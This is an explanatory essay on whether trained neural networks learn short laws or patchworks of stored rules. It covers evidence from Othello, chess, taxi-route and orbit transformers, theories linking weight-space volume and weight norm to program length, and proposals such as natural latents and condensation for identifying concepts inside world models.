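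Othello-GPT did well on both tests. A version trained on championship games had looked similar in earlier tests, but it did poorly on these and usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced some moves with other legal ones, the original version still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately. A collection of local rules can therefore track the state of a game if the training data cover enough of the possible states.

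### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters.

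| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location decoded by a probe | Compression test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. In the detour columns, each turn had a 1% or 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at 1% roughly a third of routes would include a detour. At that rate 31% of routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make this network fail in most cases.

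To see what map the directions implied, the researchers drew streets that would make the generated routes possible, using real streets wherever they could. Even the random-walk network's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

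The random-walk network nevertheless handled detours well, and 74% of its routes were valid even when three in four turns were random. An incoherent map therefore did little harm to a network whose training had covered unusual positions. The networks trained on efficient routes had little experience of being off course.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the arbitrary 1% threshold by searching for illegal moves. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, varying the data and the training method. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. They then tested the networks against an opponent program that, at each turn, played the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

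All 24 networks made illegal moves. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Many networks also became unreliable after move 150, the longest game length in the training data, although the same rules still apply.

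The researchers also had an opponent choose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. When networks trained on the largest datasets responded with an illegal move, it was also illegal on the decoded board 81–98% of the time. In those cases, the network held the information needed to avoid the mistake but didn't use it. This seems to conflict with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, but the chess probes read the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move, so earlier layers may still have used the board.

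### What a network assumes when it learns something new

Another way to test whether a network has learned a law is to train it on a new task and see how it generalizes. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics can apply it to problems other than predicting orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this test an inductive-bias probe, after the assumptions a learner relies on when data are scarce.

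For Othello, the probe assigns each board a random label, 0 or 1, so all move sequences that lead to the same board share a label. The researchers train a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences and then have it predict labels for others. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, then score whether sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and whether sequences that lead to different boards get different predictions often enough. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions contain no information about the board.

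A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training improved neither score. The trained transformer was especially likely to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced a related effect to the training signal. Probes were more accurate on squares that affect the next legal moves than on other squares. The error on the immediate next move pushes the network to represent only the relevant squares. The network still learns the others because later predictions can use them and because the same weights process every position in the sequence, but it learns them less reliably.

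Random labels are an unusually severe test because no rule connects them to the board. On more natural questions, training on the game helped a great deal. When the new task was to say which color had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The network had learned much about the board that it could reuse, even though it didn't generalize as if only the exact board mattered.

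### Orbits without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

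In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers summarized the predicted forces using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force between masses m1 and m2 at distance r proportional to m1·m2/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the search was run on the predictions of a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

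The five formulas may not be laws stored in the network, because the search had to build some formula from a short list of operations, and if the predictions are erratic, the best fit may be arbitrary. The comparison is also somewhat unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass (m2), so the network could hardly infer that mass from the positions, while the comparison method received it directly. However, the network was given two correct forces from each test orbit, which would be enough to work out the missing factor.

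Two other results avoid this problem. The forces in the first experiment were scaled so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and the network still predicted them badly. A network also failed to recover Newton's law when it was trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion.

The researchers gave a smaller test to three general-purpose models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. A model that guessed the numbers were gravitational forces could have calculated the rest from a single example, since only distance varies within an orbit. The models presumably knew Newton's law from their training text, so the test measured whether they recognized when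 to apply it. All three date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

### A reply from 2026

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. Before training, the network represents neighboring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. After training, the best linear estimate of position from the network's representations of these symbols explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Because the network represents distance so badly, it can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

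Using far fewer bins, or plain numbers with some noise added during training, repaired the map of positions. Newton's law appeared only when the network was also given less of the past as input.

| Past positions available | Best linear reading of the force (R²) | Best linear reading of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

An R² of 1 would mean a perfect reading. The effect of the short view follows from the mechanics. For a small time step Δt,

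next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. With only two positions, the network has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead, which makes long-range predictions more accurate because errors in single positions matter less.

The reply does not fully answer the original criticism. Liu and colleagues used the same solar mass in every system, which made the force easier to compute. They also relied on probes, so they did not show that their network would apply Newton's law when trained on a new task.

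### Is a patchwork of rules a failure?

Two comments under Lin and colleagues' post suggest that a collection of rules may be close to the best that Othello-GPT could do. Working out the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, because which discs a move flips depends on all the earlier flips. The network has only 8 layers and can't feed a finished board back into its early layers to process the next move, so it has to estimate many parts of the board at once and correct the errors later. Similarly, the learner in the Game of Life example had too little time to apply a short law and needed a larger model, the catalog of gliders.

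A long list of rules can also be a short law written out in full. The 1,036 patterns in Othello are all the straight runs of three or more squares, counted once from each end, so a program of a few lines could generate the whole list. Another commenter argues that an ordinary move-checking program also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. A transformer has to perform these checks in parallel and has no simple way to reuse one set of weights for every square. Finding many separate rules in the weights therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn the law. Its neurons cover about nine tenths of the patterns, which suggests that it learned most of this part of the law.

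The defense is weaker for the taxi networks. No short law describes Manhattan's street plan, so a network has to store it. This would take less than 300,000 bits, even if each entry named both intersections and the direction of the street, a tiny amount for a network with 1.5 billion parameters. Limited depth may still be part of the problem, since the routes ran to almost 100 turns and the largest networks had 48 layers. But the network trained on random walks had the same depth and handled detours, so the other networks more likely failed because of their narrower training data.

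The orbit network is a different case because its training task didn't require the force. Liu and colleagues' results show that an ellipse can predict the orbit better than the force does, so it makes sense to call the network a failure only if it was meant to handle something else, such as a planet knocked off course.

In practice, the most informative test is whether a network still follows the rules after legal but unusual events. Othello-GPT mostly passes, the networks trained on efficient taxi routes fail, and the chess networks do well until an opponent looks for their weaknesses. Varied training data helped in Othello and on the taxi routes, but it is not enough. The chess network trained on 10 million random games still made an illegal move in nearly every game against such an opponent.

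Networks can also learn more than local rules, especially if they don't have to reconstruct the state. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero receives the board as input. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that it represents the best moves later in the game and that, in some positions, its choice of the current move depends on these representations.

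## Why would training favor a short rule over stored data?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, without measuring program length. If networks still tend to end up with short rules, some other quantity must stand in for program length. Two candidates are the share of all possible weight settings that produce a given function and the size of the weights.

### Free weights as a short code

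There are 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits. If bits after a program's last instruction have no effect, a 300-bit rule leaves 700 bits free, so 2^700 of these programs begin with it, a share of 2^−300. A program that needs all 1,000 bits to store data appears only once. Picking programs uniformly at random therefore favors short ones in the same way as Solomonoff's prior, without an explicit penalty on length.

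In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob debate whether the same holds for networks, with weight settings in place of programs. A function that leaves many weights free to vary occupies a large volume of weight space. If it occupies a fraction 2^−b of the space, specifying a network that computes it takes about b bits. The volume hypothesis is that training tends to find functions with large volumes, and that these are usually the simple ones.

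*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures such volumes. For a language model with 31 million weights, it puts the chance of drawing a nearly equivalent network at random at one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, more than a plain file of the 32-bit weights would take, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the model learned. The method tends to underestimate volumes enormously, but comparisons between networks may still be informative. For example, an image classifier trained to fit its data but fail on certain other images had a smaller volume than a normally trained one.

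### Drawing networks at random

A more direct test is to take all the networks that fit the training data and measure how well a typical one does on new data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, did this for small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used a random walk from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy for a network with about 76,000 weights that sorts images into ten classes.

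| Training images | Digits, typical fitting network | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fitting network | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Most networks that fit 600 digits have therefore learned much more than those 600 answers, even though no training procedure selected these networks. Gradient descent does better, but its advantage generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The study that found random sampling performed poorly used at most 32 examples, while the one that found it competitive used far more.

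A larger volume does not always mean a better rule. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared networks trained on a small set of images with networks trained on a larger set that included it. Both fit the small set, but those trained on the larger set had much smaller volumes and did much better on new images. This is compatible with the code-length view, because a detailed rule takes more bits than a crude one and a small dataset may not justify the extra bits.

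Their result for modular arithmetic is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The rule is shorter than the list of training answers, so its volume should be larger. Yet the measured volume shrank steadily during grokking, as the networks went from stored answers to the rule. The measurement covers only the region reachable in a straight line from the trained network. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could have a larger total volume than one large region, but they did not show that this happens here.

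### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, describes how volume shrinks as one demands a closer fit. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space in which a network's average error is below ε. For small ε, and ignoring factors that change more slowly,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of the error costs λ bits.

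If a model has a single weight w and its error is w², then V(ε) is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the error adds nothing to λ. A model with D weights that each add a squared term like w² to the error has λ = D/2, but a network's λ can be far lower because many changes to its weights cancel out.

In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet gives the example of scaling up the weights into a neuron and scaling down the weights out of it, which leaves the network's behavior unchanged. This symmetry exists almost everywhere in weight space, so it cannot favor one function over another. Symmetries matter only when they are limited to some regions, where they reflect a particular way of solving the task.

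For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the theory implies that the preferred region is roughly the one with the smallest

n × loss + λ log2 n,

with the loss in bits per example. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, stress that a simple but less accurate solution can therefore win while data are scarce. If a crude solution has λ = 10 and a better one has λ = 50 and saves 0.01 bits per example, the better one takes over only at about 64,000 examples.

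The formula resembles a two-part code, but it holds in the limit of unlimited data. A network of fixed size can store only so many examples, so pure memorization fails in that limit whatever the coefficients are. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that at realistic amounts of data, the approximation's error could grow exponentially with something like the number of weights.

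### A bound that covers unfamiliar inputs

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound that holds for any amount of data. Singular learning theory assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but this bound allows the inputs to change in any way, for example from outdoor photographs to indoor ones. It assumes a Bayesian learner that starts by treating all weight settings within a large cube as equally likely. It also assumes that some program, possibly with random noise, determines the probability of each yes-or-no label from its input.

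Choose any network w* for comparison. Let C be log2 of the volume of the whole cube divided by the volume of the settings that match w*. A setting matches if, for every possible input and label, the code length it implies differs from that of w* by at most ε bits. After N labels,

expected total loss of the learner ≤ C + Nε + expected total loss of w*.

The proof follows the one for Solomonoff's error bound, but replaces the law's prior weight with 2^−C, the share of the cube that matches w*. Each matching network assigns the labels at least 2^−Nε times the probability that w* assigns them, which adds the Nε bits to the bound.

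Suppose w* applies the correct labeling rule and has C = 3,000 bits at ε = 0.001. Over 10,000 photographs, the learner's total loss is at most 3,010 bits more than that of w*. This limit includes the extra loss from every memorizing network in the cube, even those that fit the past photographs and then label new ones arbitrarily.

However, the bound applies only if the learner keeps receiving labels and updating on them. If two rules agree on all outdoor photographs but differ on indoor ones, outdoor labels cannot show which rule is correct. A learner that uses the wrong rule will make mistakes indoors until new labels correct it, and the bound limits the total error. Most deployed networks have weights that stay fixed after training, so they could repeat the same mistake forever, and the bound does not apply to them.

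Volume also limits how few bits a network can use to store data. Each weight setting produces one list of most likely labels, so the regions for different lists cannot overlap. There are 2^10,000 possible lists of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, so if the labels are coin tosses, the networks that reproduce a typical list occupy at most about 2^−10,000 of the space. Storing a random label therefore takes at least one bit and saves one bit of noise, which gives the same tie as the stored flips in the earlier example.

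A program probably takes more bits to encode in a real network than on a universal machine. In the comments under *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes trying to prove that a transformer gives a program about as much weight as a universal machine does. The obstacle was that the settings of unused neurons are not entirely free, because they must keep those neurons from disturbing the computation. The program's length was therefore multiplied by a factor above 1. If that factor were similar for rules and stored data, it would act like the multiplier c on model bits, and a network would tend not to store random mistakes even without an added penalty.

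### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay provides a different link to program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves an exact version for one kind of network. Let f be a function from strings to strings that some program computes and that gives an answer for every input. Let S(f) be the smallest possible sum of |weight/δ|^p over all weights in a network that computes f, for a fixed p of at least 1. Then

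S(f) ÷ [K(f) / log2 K(f)] → 1 as K(f) → ∞.

With p = 2, the sum is the squared size of the weights, which weight decay usually penalizes. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f.

The network is a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly until it halts. It gains one more position of working memory on each pass, so it can run any program. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and lie below a fixed maximum. This restriction is needed because a weight with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information.

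A zero weight adds nothing to S(f), and any other weight adds at least 1. A program that describes a network with m non-zero weights has to record where each one is, which takes about log2 m bits per weight. The function's complexity is therefore at most about m log2 m. Conversely, one can write a program into a large table of weights by choosing which entries are non-zero. A small circuit reads the table, and the rest of the network runs the program. The two constructions agree in the limit.

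For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. The table in the proof would need roughly 375,000, because the terms that vanish in the limit are still large at this size. For a 300-bit rule, the construction does not work. K(f) also does not account for running time. Musat cites related work by Arthur Jacot on ordinary networks without loops, which relates weight size to circuit size. This result is a closer match for networks that have to implement a repeated calculation layer by layer.

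Musat also proves that minimizing the training loss plus a suitable weight penalty gives a two-part code whose length, divided by that of the best code, tends to 1. The penalty's strength must grow with the logarithm of the best code's length. If a law compressed a million observations to a third of their raw size, this result would rule out storing them raw. It does not rule out storing the law's exceptions, which leaves the total length unchanged, or abandoning the law later, which adds too few bits to affect the ratio. A stronger penalty would favor the law alone, much as a multiplier above 1 does.

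The result concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. It also doesn't support the volume argument. Musat shows that as networks of this kind with independent random weights get larger, either almost none have small weights overall or almost none ever produce output. Whether random weights could still favor short programs in the first case is an open question.

### Training is also a search

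The arguments from volume all treat training as if it sampled from every network that fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version of this assumption is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent moves much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, and its random fluctuations are also uneven. Adding suitable noise would correct this in principle, but the sampling would take unrealistically long.

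Hänni and Vaintrob's main counterexample is parity. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of positions is odd. Specifying the subset takes 100 bits, and linear algebra can find it from little more than 100 examples. Gradient descent has difficulty finding it because a guess that is wrong about even one position does no better than chance, so no series of small improvements leads to the answer. With 1,000 examples, the rule is about 900 bits shorter than the stored labels, but a network may well store the labels anyway.

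Bushnaq accepts that what training can find matters a great deal, and calls the volume account a simplified first story. He replies that local search can, over time, develop reasoning methods that search in quite different ways. Vaintrob agrees that a network with concepts of language and logic could solve parity, though by a more roundabout route than the one with the largest volume. These replies explain how a trained network could find rules that gradient descent misses, but on these accounts volume alone no longer determines what the network learns.

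Hänni also questions whether Bayesian learning on networks generalizes well. His rough calculation suggests that learning with some extremely wide networks is more like fitting polynomials than searching for short programs. In the digit experiments, gradient descent beat the typical fitting network at every size tested, so departing from random sampling can help.

### Which functions have large volumes?

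Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, questions whether the theory explains generalization. He constructs a model with 15 weights that represents polynomials of degree four, and chooses how the weights map to polynomials so that an implausible polynomial has a lower learning coefficient than a simple one. The model meets the theory's assumptions but would generalize badly from a few data points. He concludes that networks generalize because of the particular way they turn weights into functions, and thinks researchers should study that directly.

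In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet says he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalize. He concedes that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, but he sees progress in reducing that question to why networks have low coefficients on such data. He also points out that the coefficient measures how much is needed to refine a nearly correct solution, not the length of a program.

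The mathematician Patrick Forré replies that the coefficient, λ, already depends on how weights map to functions, and that a Bayesian learner's expected error approaches λ/n. Both points are correct, but neither explains which functions get a low λ. Another participant partly answers this with an example. If a network with three neurons generated the data and a network with four is learning them, there are many ways for the spare neuron to split another neuron's contribution or contribute nothing, which lowers λ. Functions that need fewer neurons therefore occupy a larger volume of weight space. Skalse accepts that his polynomial model is artificial and that a low λ probably goes with simplicity in real networks. He still objects that this link follows from facts about networks, which the general theorems don't supply.

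### Predictions about memorization

The volume argument predicts how much harder it is to store a wrong label than to learn a correct one. Typical binary networks that fit 600 digits classify 75% of new digits correctly, so requiring one more correct label should remove about a quarter of the networks, a reduction of 0.4 bits. Requiring a randomly chosen wrong label instead should leave only about 3% of the networks, a reduction of about 5 bits. The counting method of Pakman and colleagues could test whether these reductions persist as wrong labels accumulate.

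For modular addition, one could compare how often training produces a network that memorizes the answers with the share of all networks fitting the training data that do so. When a commenter cited memorization as evidence that training is not Bayesian sampling, Skalse asked whether these two frequencies differ. If they do, the result depends on how gradient descent searches, as well as on the volume of parameter space each kind of solution occupies. Parity would be a harsher test, because the rule occupies far more volume than memorized answers, but gradient descent has no gradual path to it.

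In the example of the labeler's systematic mistakes, the factor on program length should affect how many labels a learner needs before it adopts the mistakes. A learner that minimizes ordinary code length adopts them at about 1,750 labels, and one that weights program length by a factor of 4 would adopt them at about 7,000. One could therefore estimate the factor by training networks on growing sets of such labels, provided one knew the lengths of the rule and the mistakes in the network's encoding.

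In looped networks like Musat's, the smallest weights that can store m random bits should grow like m / log2 m, while the smallest weights that can implement a fixed rule should stay constant as examples accumulate. Varma and colleagues found a similar contrast in ordinary networks. If the weights of trained looped networks grow in direct proportion to m, training is not finding the compact storage that the theorem allows.

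## Does the split reveal the concepts inside a world model?

Even a world model that stores no past data can be hard to interpret. Suppose a system predicts the world by tracking atoms, and its designer wants it to make as much diamond as possible. A planner could compare actions using a function that takes a state of the model and returns the mass of diamond in it, but to write that function, the designer has to know which patterns in the state represent diamond. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a learned world model correspond to human concepts, and diamond is its standard example.

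Researchers found a board inside Othello-GPT using probes, which they could train on the true state of every square. A designer looking for a model's concept of a diamond can label camera images, but a probe trained on those labels may respond to anything that looks like a diamond, including a photograph of one. Searching for carbon atoms in a crystal lattice fails if the model does not describe the world in atoms or later replaces them with a better physical theory. The alternative is to derive the concepts from the model itself.

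### Whole programs and their parts

On the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed algorithmic statistics, and the structure function in particular, as the framework for this task. Another replied that the structure function selects whole programs and does not identify the parts inside them. For a long video of dogs, it yields programs that generate sets of videos. One program might simulate atoms, with each dog a stable cloud of them, but the structure function does not help find the clouds.

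By definition, the curve depends only on the complexity of a set and the number of its members, so two programs that list the same set count as the same model, even if they work differently inside. If the simplest model is just a time-limited universal machine, even the dogs count as noise.

At best, the curve separates levels of description. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* discusses a proposal by Bédard and Bergeron that identifies emergence with several sharp drops in the curve. A gas might have one drop for a model based on temperature and pressure and another for a model of its molecules. Both models describe all the data, though, and neither drop marks an object within it.

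One response is to allow only programs whose parts have a known meaning. A designer could use a quantum chemistry simulation as the fixed laws and search only for a starting state and a rule that turns the simulation's states into predictions. Diamonds should then be easy to spot. But such a simulation can represent a computer, so the search may find a starting state that contains a computer running a different model. That model could even predict better, because it would not have to simulate every particle in equal detail.

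### Limiting the size of each part

Modular induction tries to prevent this by building the world model out of small pieces. It describes a static world with a series of generating functions Γ0, …, ΓN, each of which may call the ones before it. A function for oak leaves would output an average leaf when it receives no input, and more unusual leaves when it receives more bits. The search minimizes

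the sum over i of K(Γi | Γ0, …, Γi−1) + the number of input bits from which ΓN outputs the whole world,

and no single function may exceed a fixed complexity θ.

The cap is there because one large program is always the best way to share code. An earlier version of the method, which had no cap, stored a prototype for each concept and the difference between the prototype and each instance. The optimal solution was a single prototype consisting of the entire world.

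The cap does not solve the problem, because one of the functions can be an interpreter, as in Bloem and colleagues' objection to sophistication. The rest of the world model can then be supplied as input, which is not capped. A very small θ would prevent any single function from containing an interpreter, but the search could split the interpreter across several functions.

The basic idea may work for exact repetition. In the Game of Life, a search for repeated patterns should find the beehive, a common shape that never changes, and then larger shapes that contain it. But it would treat the four ways of attaching a tail to a beehive as four unrelated patterns, and two oak trees share no atom-by-atom pattern. The proposal leaves this problem unsolved, but suggests that the solution may be to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

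### What two batches of coin flips share

Natural latents take a different starting point, the relations between separate parts of the data. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over two observations X1 and X2 if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X1 gives no further information about X2.
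- Redundancy: X1 alone determines Λ, and so does X2 alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close. Measuring either half of the container is enough to determine it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one half give almost no further information about those in the other.

In the paper's main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, give X1 and X2 the same probabilities but may explain them with different latent variables, both of which must satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If X1 and X2 each reveal Alice's latent, Bob's latent must also contain that information, because it accounts for everything X1 and X2 have in common. Conversely, Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each for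 the guarantee to hold.

The theorem tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε_med bits and each observation leaves up to ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

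The winning side is easy to recover but is not a natural latent. Batches with 510 heads and 900 heads have the same winner, yet they predict very different second batches. Under the same assumptions, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winner accounts for less than one bit. The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly, but no finite number of flips can determine it. Approximate calculations show that rounding the bias makes it easier to determine but increases the mediation error.

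| Latent variable | Information the batches still share, bits | Uncertainty about the latent after one batch, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Winning side in the first batch | 2.9 | at most 0.06 |
| Bias in steps of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Bias in steps of 0.01 | near 0 | 2.3 |
| Exact bias | 0 | unlimited |

Longer batches share more information but do not remove this trade-off. Even in this simple case, the bias is natural only to within a bit or two. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that has the same value when calculated from either part and that accounts for all the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that many distributions have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

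For diamonds, the theorem would guarantee that a translation exists without supplying it. The positions of all the atoms determine the mass of diamond, but the function that calculates the mass from the positions may be arbitrarily long or slow. The theorem also assumes that the person and the machine divide the world into the same X1 and X2.

### The version for shortest programs

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* applies the idea to individual strings. A machine prints each string x_i from a shared string Λ and a private string φ_i. Mediation now means that Λ and all the private strings together are close to the shortest description of the whole dataset. Redundancy means that Λ and φ_i together are close to the shortest description of x_i alone. If two shared strings meet both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other.

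The conditions place the law in Λ and the noise in the private strings, and they avoid the ties that were a problem for sophistication. Suppose the 1,000 alternating observations are divided into two halves of 500, each with 25 flips. The law takes 50 bits, and the flips in each half take about 140 bits.

| Shared string | Both halves, bits | Second half alone, bits | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
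| Universal machine only | 380 | 190 | mediation, by 50 bits |
| The law | 330 | 190 | none |
| The law and the first half's flips | 330 | 330 | redundancy, by 140 bits |

If the shared string contains only a universal machine, each private string has to repeat the law. If the shared string includes the first half's flips, the description of the second half includes 140 bits that it does not need. For two recordings of the video game in the earlier example, sharing only the universal machine would waste a million bits, because each private string would have to contain the game's program. Dividing the data into parts therefore does what a tolerance on a single string could not. But each part must be long enough for the law to save more bits than it takes to state. In the example with the flips, that takes about 70 observations, and in shorter parts the law fails the redundancy condition.

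A published review of the post calls for rigorous examples or proofs that such latents exist, and suggests studying the link with sophistication. It also offers a recipe that might work: choose a complex program that halts on every input, run it on several long random strings, and take the outputs as the data. The recipe needs a further condition, because a program could copy its input unchanged except on a few inputs that almost never occur. The program would then fail redundancy, since the outputs would reveal hardly anything about it.

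In the story behind the post's title, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink, and the bartender serves another of the same kind. If both find a natural latent over the drinks of that kind, their concepts of that kind must nearly agree. When there are several kinds, there is only one way to group the drinks if every group has its own latent and the groups share nothing. Beer and wine share a lot, so the post treats whatever all drinks have in common as background knowledge. It also assumes that both people pick out the same individual drinks in the room, which it calls its "most egregious simplification".

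### From atoms to dogs

A dog is a harder case than a temperature, because you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog. Ruthenis raises this difficulty for natural latents in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*. Diamond is in between. One carbon atom looks the same in diamond and graphite, but the crystal lattice is visible in a speck of a few thousand atoms, so specks could serve as the parts.

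Ruthenis wants to build a readable world model directly instead of searching for concepts in a trained network. For every subset of the variables, the procedure extracts the information that all the members share. It then removes from each factor whatever a larger subset also shares, and deletes the factors left empty. In a toy shop, one factor would belong to all products, another to toys, and others to toy cars and construction sets. A LEGO car would combine all four. However, a single factor need not be a concept, because the factor that turns "product" into "toy" may mean nothing without the factor for products.

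To include dogs, the procedure also needs synergistic information, which appears only in a combination of variables. Ruthenis gives the example of a 100 × 100 grid with eight adjacent cells lit. Looking at one cell reveals almost nothing about the shape the lit cells form. Ruthenis adds such shapes as extra variables, but this counts some information twice. For example, two independent coin tosses take two bits to describe, but adding a variable for whether they match raises the total to three. Ruthenis has only a tentative answer to this. The number of subsets also doubles with each new variable, and researchers disagree on how to measure the information that several variables share. The scheme is so far only a plan for an algorithm and hasn't been shown to find dogs in a record of atoms.

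### Filing information by the questions it answers

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives a description a different goal, which is to keep the amount of text retrieved small for every set of questions, no matter how much is stored in total. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag.

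*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example that shows how this differs from compression. A fair coin flip determines the topic of a three-word text, animals or tools. Each word is then one of two options for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The text contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| Filing system | Bits read for word 1 | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for all three |
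|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shared topic, plus one choice per word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only the third system requires the minimum amount of reading for every question. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close to this minimum approximately agree. For any set of observations, the notebooks that apply to every observation in the set contain nearly the same information in both systems. A natural latent corresponds to one shared notebook plus a private one for each observation, which holds the noise, so condensation extends the agreement to concepts at many levels.

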